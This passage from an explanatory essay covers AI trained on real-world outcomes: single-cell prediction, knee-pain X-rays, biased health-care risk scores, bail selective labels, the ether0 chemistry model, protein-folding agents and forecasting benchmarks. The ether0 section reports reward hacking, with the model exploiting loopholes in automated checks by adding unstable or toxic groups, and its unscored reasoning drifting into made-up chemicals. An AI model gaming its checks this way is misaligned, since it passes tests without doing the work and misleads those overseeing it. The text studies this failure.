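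Newer results are mixed. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that its own deep model beat the best existing methods in every setting it tested. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that the question is still open, because deep models do better on some measures. *The Delta Gap* (2026) again found that a trivial linear method beat every deep model it tested.

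In November 2026, *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) improved on the linear approach with BiPert, a method that predicts how a new cell line will respond, given the results of some experiments in that line and many in others. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the previous linear method. On a harder pair of cell lines, it was 0.25, compared with 0.12. These correlations are still modest.

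Sharma and Zelezniak also tested the reverse task, identifying which of 1,157 genes somebody had switched down from the state of the cells. They compared their method with ExPert, a deep network, and counted how often the right gene was among the top ten guesses:

| Test cells | ExPert (deep network) | BiPert-ID (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| Same donor seen in training, under another condition | 75% | 44% |
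| New donor | 26% | 38% |
| New cell line | 43% | 54% |

The network was much better when its training data included cells from the same person, and worse otherwise. A benchmark made up mostly of donors from the training data would have favored the wrong method for studying new donors.

### What looks necessary, and what a general question lacks

Three successes and three harder cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, especially because the harder cases differ from the successes in several ways. Still, some conclusions seem reasonable.

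Learning from outcomes seems to require a sound score, one that comes from the world and improves only when the system gets better at what people care about. The cell contest had measurements but lacked a good score. The scored examples must also resemble the cases the system will meet. Deep networks did badly on new cell lines, AlphaFold 3 did worse on unfamiliar drug-like molecules, and KataGo lost to an attack that self-play had not prepared it for. Finally, the examples must share stable patterns that the system can learn. The laws of physics are the same for every protein and every storm, so learning from one case helps with the next. When success depends on people, the examples must include people.

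Running its own trials mainly helps a system get enough examples, so it is essential only where existing records fall short. Fast scoring and cheap computing speed up learning. Human examples and built-in knowledge, such as the symmetry of a Go board, save work, but AlphaZero learned without either.

For a general factual question, such as whether a moderate amount of coffee protects the heart, a language model can't run a study, and no simulator can compute the answer. Researchers' published estimates could be used to score the model's answer, but they may share an error. Other questions, such as who won an election, do have settled answers, but people can already answer most of them.

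Facts are also less connected than positions in Go. Knowing who won the 1954 World Cup doesn't help answer a question about coffee. A model could still learn something general from many scored questions, such as which kinds of source tend to be right or how often surprising findings hold up. That depends less on the number of questions available than on whether such a skill is stable enough to learn and whether the questions with known answers are similar enough to those without. A model also learns very little from each answer compared with a protein structure, so it would need a great many answers or have to use each one much better.

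## What can be learned from medical and laboratory outcomes, which are fewer and messier?

A patient's medical record often contains both an expert's opinion and the patient's own experience, so researchers can check what a program gains by learning from the patient's experience instead of the expert's opinion. But medical and laboratory outcomes cost more to collect than weather records, and people's decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees.

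### X-rays and reported pain

Osteoarthritis wears away the knee joint, and radiologists usually rate its severity from X-rays using a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Researchers developed this scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade misses.

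Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested these explanations in a study published in 2021. According to slides from the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' experience of pain are much harder to find. The team used a research project that had collected both X-rays and pain scores from 4,172 people. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain score each patient had reported for the X-rayed knee, then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

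The scores of Black patients and other patients differed by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of it. After they adjusted for the network's prediction, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network explained 43%. They found the same pattern for income and education:

| Patients compared | Pain gap explained by the radiologists' grade | Pain gap explained by the network |
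|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients could not fully explain its result. It evidently used information in the images that the grade leaves out, and a network trained on the grades would have learned to ignore that information.

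When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. When they trained it on equally large sets that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using, and they had not tested it on patients from another study. Radiologists also don't assign the grade to predict pain, so the network has not beaten an expert who was trying to predict it. The researchers calculated that using the network's severity score in place of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. Finding out whether those patients would benefit would require outcomes from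 surgery.

### When spending stands in for illness

Many US health systems use commercial risk-scoring software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores that one widely used program gave patients at a large hospital with their diagnoses, test results and costs. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The program had learned from an objective record, but it predicted spending on health care rather than illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care.

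*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for Stoyanovich and Wood's data science course, reprints the study's figures. The program automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Closing this gap would have raised Black patients' share of automatic enrollments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

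Across all patients, Black patients averaged $8,442 a year in medical costs and 1.90 active conditions, while White patients averaged $7,540 and 1.20. That is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. The comparison is crude, since some conditions cost more to treat than others, but it suggests why the program's forecast of spending underestimated illness in Black patients.

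Spending was a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Even a perfect forecast of every patient's spending would have had the same fault. A proper scoring rule would still have given that forecast the best possible score, because such rules reward accurate forecasts of whatever quantity the developers chose.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this error label bias. It also describes a model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped predict strokes. None of these is relevant to strokes, but they identify people who use health care a lot. One possible explanation is that doctors are more likely to record a stroke in someone they see often.

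*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings on spending come from one program at one medical centre, though Obermeyer and colleagues describe the program as typical of tools applied to about 200 million Americans a year. It also reports that they later developed a fairer and more accurate version, so a poor proxy can be replaced once somebody notices it. The researchers could notice this one because the hospital also had diagnoses and test results, which measured illness more directly than spending did.

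### Bail, where a judge decides which outcomes exist

A US judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial considers whether the defendant will come back to court. If the judge refuses release, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors with formalising this as the selective labels problem, in which human decisions determine whether anyone observes the true outcome.

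Suppose 200 defendants look identical in the court's files. The judge also notices whether relatives came to the hearing, which nobody writes down. If released, 20% of the 100 defendants whose relatives came would miss their trial, compared with 60% of the 100 whose relatives did not come. The judge releases 90 from the first group and 10 from the second.

| | Would miss trial | Released | Released and miss trial |
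|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives came | 20 of 100 | 90 | 18 |
| Relatives did not come | 60 of 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 100 | 24 |

A model trained on the court's outcomes predicts that defendants like these miss their trial 24% of the time, but the true rate for the whole group is 40%. If the court relied on that prediction and released everyone in the group, there would be two-thirds more missed trials than it expected.

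The Brier score can be calculated only for the defendants who were released, so the wrong forecast gets the better score. For them, a forecast of 24% has an average squared error of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.18, while the correct figure for the whole group, 40%, has an error of 0.21. If the outcomes of all 200 defendants were known, the 40% forecast would have the lower error, 0.24 compared with 0.27. More records of the same kind would only narrow the model's uncertainty around the wrong figure.

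Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a model decides better than judges do, since the model may recommend releasing people whom the judge detained. Researchers can partly get around this if courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. The researchers can have the model choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then count how many of the other 70 missed their trial. The court knows what all 70 did, so this count can be compared directly with the same count for the strict judge's 70. The method tests only how well the model chooses extra people to detain. It can't show what would happen if the model released someone whom even the lenient judge detained.

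Even a fair comparison on missed trials may not show who decides better, because judges may also care about other outcomes, such as violent crime.

In medicine, doctors' opinions commonly affect which outcomes get recorded. If doctors order a test mainly for patients they already suspect of having a disease, the results provide little information about everyone else. Weather models don't have this problem, because temperatures are recorded regardless of what forecasters think.

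### Training a language model on chemistry problems

Language models can also learn from laboratory results. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse. FutureHouse took a general language model with 24 billion adjustable numbers and trained it by reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry problems. Each answer is a molecule or a reaction, written as a line of text (ethanol, for example, is CCO). An answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes a check and usually 0 if it doesn't.

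Narayanan and colleagues call the problems "experimentally-grounded" because they built them almost entirely from molecules that chemists have made. But some of the checks depend on an experiment much more closely than others. The table below groups the tasks by what decides the reward. The counts add up to slightly less than the stated total, as they do in the paper's own breakdown.

| What decides the reward | Examples of tasks | Problems |
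|---|---|---|
| A measured property of the molecule | Choose the molecule with a given scent, toxicity or effect on a receptor | 16,000 |
| The recorded product of a reaction | Predict what a mixture of chemicals produces | 61,000 |
| The known structure of a molecule | Identify a molecule from a description or from its formula and the organism it came from | 128,000 |
| Rules that a program can check | Draw a molecule with a given formula, or from its systematic name | 243,000 |
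| Another model's prediction | Make a molecule more soluble, or propose a way to make it | 183,000 |

Only about 2.5% of the problems ask about a measured property such as toxicity or smell. These are all multiple-choice, because no program can accurately compute the answers. If the model designed a new molecule, nobody would know what it smelled like, so the model can only choose among molecules that somebody has already tested. As with bail, past human decisions determine which outcomes the model can learn from.

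The training method compares several answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the update depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} ,$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If one answer out of four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the first more probable and the others less probable. If all four are right or all four are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns almost nothing from the question. Such groups could make up 90% of a training batch, so the team kept a list of questions that had recently produced mixed results and returned to them more often.

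The problems were too hard for the method to work efficiently from scratch. The team first trained the model on 14,021 worked attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, including wrong ones, since R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. They then trained seven copies separately on different groups of tasks and used the copies' correct solutions to train a single model, which then practised on all the tasks.

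### How well ether0 predicted experiments

Predicting the product of a chemical reaction directly tests a model's ability to predict experimental results. After training on 46,000 reactions, ether0 named the main product correctly in 70% of test cases. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised network trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, scored 64.1%. When retrained on the smaller set used for ether0, the specialised network never exceeded 30%. Ether0 may have needed fewer examples because it had already learned from a great deal of text and could practise each problem repeatedly.

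On the multiple-choice questions, most of which concern measured properties, ether0 scored 50.1% and OpenAI's o1, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 52.2%. Ether0 beat all the general models in the comparison only when each question came with one labelled example. It had a clear lead on open-ended tasks, such as drawing a molecule with a given formula. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this is because they had many more open-ended problems, and because most of those have several acceptable answers, which let the model explore without memorising. Learning from automatic checks therefore worked much better here than learning from measurements.

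The ether0 paper also reports that the model beat human experts at designing molecules. The experts were three chemists with doctorates and one doctoral student, who could use a drawing program but could not look anything up. The team removed questions that the experts considered impossible without tools. Working chemists have databases and software, so the result is weak evidence that ether0 would outperform them in practice.

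Leakage, where test answers or close relatives of them appear in the training data, could also have raised the scores. For six of the nine kinds of multiple-choice question, the team made sure that no compound in a training question was linked to one in a test question. But the other three kinds (scent, receptor binding and hazard labels) supplied nearly three-quarters of the questions, and the team split those at random, so closely related molecules could appear in both the training and test sets. For reactions, the team filtered the test set by main product. These precautions can't rule out that the original language model had been trained on some of the answers before the chemistry training began, because the questions come largely from public databases.

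### Loopholes in the checks

When a program or another model judged its answers, ether0 found ways to pass without doing good chemistry. When asked for a molecule with a certain number of oxygen atoms, it inserted peroxides, which are often unstable. To raise predicted solubility, it added hydrazines, which are mostly toxic. The team tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard drug-likeness score, and all of them left loopholes.

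They eventually required every ring and every small cluster of atoms in an answer to appear in a molecule from their source databases. This check worked better, though it also rejects any new design with a part that isn't in those databases. The model still overused nitro groups, which chemists prefer to avoid in drugs, so the team added a bonus for answers without them.

The reward also didn't score the reasoning that ether0 wrote before each answer. As the model's accuracy rose, its reasoning began to include made-up chemicals and stray characters from other alphabets. After the team filtered out examples with Arabic characters, the model started using Cyrillic ones. Filtering out poor reasoning improved accuracy by a few percentage points, and expert reviewers found the final model's reasoning generally coherent. But rewarding only correct answers doesn't directly train a model to explain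 them truthfully.

Ether0's training included no new experiments. If a laboratory made and tested whatever the model proposed, training would no longer be limited to compounds that people had already measured, and there would be no simulated test for the model to exploit. Laboratory testing would also be far slower. Ether0's final round of training took only four days because software checked the answers, about 2.6 million of them at four attempts for each of 640,730 problems.

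### Coding agents that predict protein structures

Language models can now write and run their own programs, so they might predict an experimental result by computing it. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) tested this with 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents had a fixed time to predict the full structure of proteins from CASP16, the 2024 round of the blind test, without using a specialised neural network such as AlphaFold. They could search databases of known sequences and structures in one condition but not in the other.

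The best agent, Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT score of 56.9 out of 100 with the databases and 24.1 without them. With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that have a closely related known structure. On proteins where a search found no such structure, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3.

The low score without databases suggests that the agents had not memorised the CASP16 answers, which had been public for some time. It also suggests that general knowledge of proteins is a poor substitute for measurements. Zheng and co-authors conclude, more optimistically, that people have underestimated these agents. The score of 56.9 is a strong result for a general-purpose system that had to write its own folding software, but much of it depended on structures that laboratories had already measured.

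An agent that can make many attempts needs some way to recognise the best one. Zheng and co-authors tested whether physics-based scores could do this, using Rosetta, a long-established program for modelling proteins, and a traditional force field, which estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The scores identified the better of two attempts by the same agent barely more often than chance.

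AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because its search found better moves to copy, but a coding agent with no better guide than these energy scores would learn little from practising on its own attempts. AlphaFold 2 can estimate which of its predictions are good, but it learned to do this from measured structures.

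## Can a language model learn from events that have since happened?

News reports regularly contain the answers to questions that were open a few weeks earlier, such as who would win an election or whether a central bank would cut interest rates. They cover far more subjects than laboratory measurements do, and nobody has to run an experiment to get them. A language model has no information about events after its training text ends, so it has to forecast them even when people already know the outcomes.

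### Training on resolved questions

Developers start with a question whose answer is now public. They pick a date before the answer came out, give the model news from before that date, and ask for the probability that the event will happen. A program then scores the probability against the outcome, usually with the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the better attempts more probable, as in ether0's chemistry training. Suppose four attempts give 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, averaging 0.235. Lower scores are better, so training reinforces the reasoning behind the last two attempts, and the 80% attempt most. If the event had not happened, training would have reinforced the 30% attempt most. Each outcome pushes the model's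 forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and these pushes balance at the right probability only over many similar questions.

Rescaling the rewards can upset this balance. Ether0's method divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, and Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that this made a forecasting model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one attempt answers 90% while another answers 100%. If the event happens, the 100% answer has the better Brier score by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% answer is worse by 0.19, so 90% is the better answer on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences equally large. The 100% answer then gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't, and because the event happens nine times out of ten, training pushes the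 model towards certainty.

With the division, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. It gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Without the division, only 7.9% of its forecasts were that extreme, but the model began mixing Chinese into its English and writing nonsense. Turtel and his co-authors added penalties for such text, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

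### How answers leak

A model can score well on past events without any forecasting skill if its training text or search results reveal the answers. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that later analyses found serious flaws in several 2024 claims that AI had nearly matched the best human forecasters. Some test events had happened before the model's training text ended, some searches had returned articles written after the event, and some tests had too few questions to support the conclusion.

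The obvious precaution is to test a model only on events that happened after its training text ends, but developers don't always publish that date. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained versions of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models with no official cutoff date. The models gave varying answers when asked for the date, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The researchers therefore tested only on events from May 2025 onwards, because the models had been released in April.

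News searches are harder to control because a web page may carry an old date but contain later additions, and a search engine may rank pages using what has happened since. Chandak and colleagues avoided live search by using monthly snapshots of news sites from a public archive, and they gave the model nothing from the last month before each question resolved. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar archive of 18.8 million dated articles, so they can replay the same event at several dates and give every model the same news.

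Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search the live web but filtered the results. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed text dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check each remaining result for hints of the answer. The filters also made research harder. When the trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month, the filters rejected two pages it tried to read. It first put the chance at 8%, based on what it knew about Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. Then it found an April 2026 article about current negotiations and raised its forecast to 75%. It submitted 20% because the talks seemed to be going through intermediaries. The question resolved as no.

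A question's wording can also reveal its answer. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles, and over 40% of those that passed the first checks contained the answer. Another model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a simple text search removed the rest. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions instead made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the wording.

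Even the choice of questions can leak information. Suppose there are 100 questions, each about whether a different official will resign by December. Ten officials resign by June and another ten resign later in the year. In June, only the questions about the first ten are resolved, so the answer to every resolved question is yes, although the true rate is 20%. As with bail, the recorded outcomes are a biased sample. Turtel and his co-authors kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed by the time they built the test set.

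### What the training achieved

In the 2025 study, Turtel and his co-authors trained a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. The model's Brier score on 1,265 later questions improved from 0.215 to 0.199. Training on 100,000 more questions written by a program, and combining seven forecasts per question, improved it to 0.190. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Market prices from the same moment scored 0.151, so the extra questions and combined forecasts brought the total improvement to about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market.

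Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 questions from news for *Future-as-Label*, a later paper from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs. A separate language model decided each outcome from later articles, without seeing the forecasts. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, but it punishes confident mistakes more severely. A forecast that gives 1% to an event that happens loses 4.6 points, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1.

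On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion adjustable numbers by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. A Qwen3 model seven times its size scored 0.211. The gain was large partly because the model did barely better than a constant forecast of 50% before training. The test forecasts begin in February 2025, two months before the models' release, so the models may have read about some of the earliest events. However, the model's poor score before training suggests that it didn't remember many answers.

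Another weakness of training on yes-or-no questions is that a model has a good chance of being right for bad reasons, which training then reinforces. Chandak and colleagues instead used questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. They started with about 248,000 articles and ended with 52,183 questions. To check the recorded answers, they gave another model the source articles. Its answers matched 95% of the time, so a small share of the recorded answers may be wrong.

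The model had to give an answer and its confidence $q$ in that answer. The version of the Brier score for such questions gives $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated at 10% confidence, scores 0.19 if right and −0.01 if wrong, for an average of 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with no confidence scores 0. Because guessing gained so little, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

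Chandak and colleagues added one point for a right answer. This raised the average reward for that guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its real probability. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score on 302 test questions than OpenAI's open model with 120 billion. It was also right more often than the largest Qwen3 model, but less often than some other large models.

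Afifi and colleagues then included the search for evidence in training, so that the reward could shape what the model looked for as well as how it reasoned. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions and a Qwen3.5 model that activates only 3 billion of its 35 billion adjustable numbers at a time. On 265 later questions, it scored 0.254, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other leading models. They present this as beating the frontier at about 5% of the cost. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than all five models. The questions were hard, because the team kept only those that the market priced between 10% and 90%, but the market still scored 0.189.

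| Study | Trained model | Best general model compared | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 0.179 | 0.211 | Not reported |
| Afifi and colleagues | 0.254 | 0.256 | 0.189 |

The rows use different questions, so only scores within a row are comparable.

### How little one outcome teaches

The difference between 0.254 and 0.256 is too small to mean much on 265 questions. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.6. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. The average gain is

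$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01 .$$

The worse forecaster gets the better score on 30% of questions. The gain per question has a standard deviation of $0.20 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.092. Over $n$ questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092 divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The expected gain of 0.01 equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 340. Even with that many questions, the measured gain would fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

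In general, if the chance is $p$ and the worse forecaster is off by $\delta$, the number of questions needed is

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} .$$

An error of 0.2 takes 84 questions to detect, but an error of 0.05 takes about 1,340. Confirming a difference of 0.002 in the Brier score would take more than 8,000 questions if the spread were the same as in the example.

Real questions also have different true probabilities, which nobody knows, and related questions may resolve together, since one election can settle dozens. Training has the same problem as testing, because the model must learn from results that often favour the worse forecast. Lee and colleagues add that similar events may be too rare for the noise to average out. More questions do help, and Chandak and colleagues found that forecasts kept improving as they added training data.

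### Models against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The AI systems forecast events that have not happened yet, so there are no answers to leak.

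In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute reported a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi overall, which means that chance would often produce a gap this large between equally accurate forecasters. This does not prove that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

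Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the institute concedes that its statistical comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

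ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for market questions, so Good Judgment also asked whether the systems were forecasting at all. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts to measure what the entrants added to the market price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

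That test was slightly harder than beating the price the entrants saw, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. Dominus calculated the score for copying the older price, and 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard did no better. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. They scored 68.1 with the price, but copying it unchanged would have scored 70.9.

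Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Their average Brier scores were better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, and both differences pass an ordinary significance test. Dominus argues that these two can fairly skip the correction for multiple comparisons because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts, so copying the prices can't explain why they scored worse than Cassi.

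Comparing each forecast with the market's on the same question also answers part of the objection about the 2024 baseline, since the scores don't depend on how hard each year's questions were. But this works only if the market has stayed equally accurate. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of one forecasting company predicts that AI systems will soon dominate these markets. If they do, the market price will no longer show how well people forecast. The comparison with people also rests on only 57 resolved market questions.

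On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and programs, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and the contest rewards forecasts that stay close to the answer for a long time, which probably suits programs that can keep every forecast up to date. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such placings "more like exhibition results".

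A fairer test, also from Metaculus, gives the same questions to ten of its professional forecasters (Pros) and a team of the ten best bots before anyone knows the answers. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
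| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. For spring, Metaculus gave a range from −4.87 to 2.37. The change since 2025 is much larger than these margins. Still, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in summer 2026.

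The bots have roughly caught up with top human teams on short-term questions, but they haven't surpassed them as AlphaZero surpassed chess players. The Pros may use AI for research, as Telling the Future says top forecasters already do. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

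### How much of this came from learning from outcomes?

Most of the recent progress probably came from better general models and tools. Lee and colleagues cite ForecastBench's 2024 results, in which general models' forecasts improved with their overall ability and training compute. GPT-4o scored 0.133 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122, while older models scored above 0.2 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's description of Cassi's system mentions searching, filtering and combining several models, but no training on resolved questions. Some other high-ranking entrants use models they trained themselves, so training on outcomes may have contributed to their results.

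Searching for news helps almost every model. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events, and research tools improved the Brier score of all of them. With the tools, accuracy also rose as an event approached, while without them it stayed flat. The best model's score of 0.546 was still worse than the market's 0.498. These scores are higher than the earlier ones because most of the questions had more than two possible answers. Chandak and colleagues found that relevant news articles raised accuracy by 9–18%, before any training on forecasts.

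The effect of training is clearest when the same model is given the same test before and after. The gain was 0.016 in the first Turtel paper, before extra questions were added and forecasts combined. It was 0.068 in *Future-as-Label*, where taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gained only 0.008. Both gains came from fairly small models that started far behind the best forecasters. Even if a small trained model beats a larger untrained one, that doesn't show how much the larger model would gain from training.

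The training may also improve a model's stated probabilities more than its ability to predict events. Afifi and colleagues found the largest and most reliable gains in calibration and in how often the model submitted a forecast at all. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. They also found that withholding the market price worsened the Brier scores of the leading general models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured.

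Training and research can reinforce each other, however. Afifi and colleagues describe work by Jeen and co-authors, who trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 questions. Training raised its score on Metaculus questions by 7 points when it had research material and by 3 when it didn't. The trained model did marginally better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This is some evidence that outcome training can make a fairly large model as good as the best general models of its time, but not that it can make a model better than the best people.

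### Distant, conditional and causal questions

The training questions in *Future-as-Label* were about events days or weeks ahead, and those in *Do Your Own Research* were about events 7 to 90 days ahead. Developers can't train a model on the outcome of a forecast for 2050 until 2050. They could test a model's long-range forecasts on recent decades, but they would first have to remove what it knows about them. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

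Good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones, even in the short term. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author discussed these limits with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Past rates of change are usually a good guide to the future but may be a poor one in a field that is speeding up. Some of the researchers thought these misses might amount to one large error rather than several separate ones, since AI's abilities tend to improve together.

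Conditional questions are another problem. Someone choosing a policy wants to know what will happen if the government adopts it and if it doesn't, but only one of these forecasts can be checked against an outcome. About a year earlier, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and are working on a new test.

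Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. If voters turn against the governing party because the economy is bad, the economy may well be worse in the year after an opposition victory than after a government victory, but the opposition's victory didn't cause that. One possible remedy is to ask for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in who won. But ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, and at most one will happen, so forecasts for the rest can't be checked against outcomes.

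The institute is using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, to study the problem. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see directly what the decision caused. This lets them measure whether AI systems forecast the effects of decisions less accurately than they forecast ordinary events in the game. The experiment can't show how accurately the systems would forecast the effects of a real policy, because researchers can't rerun a country's history with a different policy.

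## Can recorded facts serve as ground truth for general questions?

Encyclopedias, databases and reference books contain answers to millions of questions, so developers who score a model against them don't have to wait for an event or pay for an experiment. If a question has a short answer, a program or a second language model compares the model's answer with a stored reference answer. If the answer is longer, such as a biography, the second model checks it against documents from a search. People wrote those documents, so any mistakes in them end up in the training signal.

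### What "I don't know" should earn

Developers also have to decide how to score "I don't know." *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores for it on small models. The main experiment trained a Llama model with 8 billion adjustable numbers on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it search results with each question. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and "I don't know" scored between −1 and 0.5 across versions.

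A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average by answering. If "I don't know" earns $a$, answering is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2} .$$

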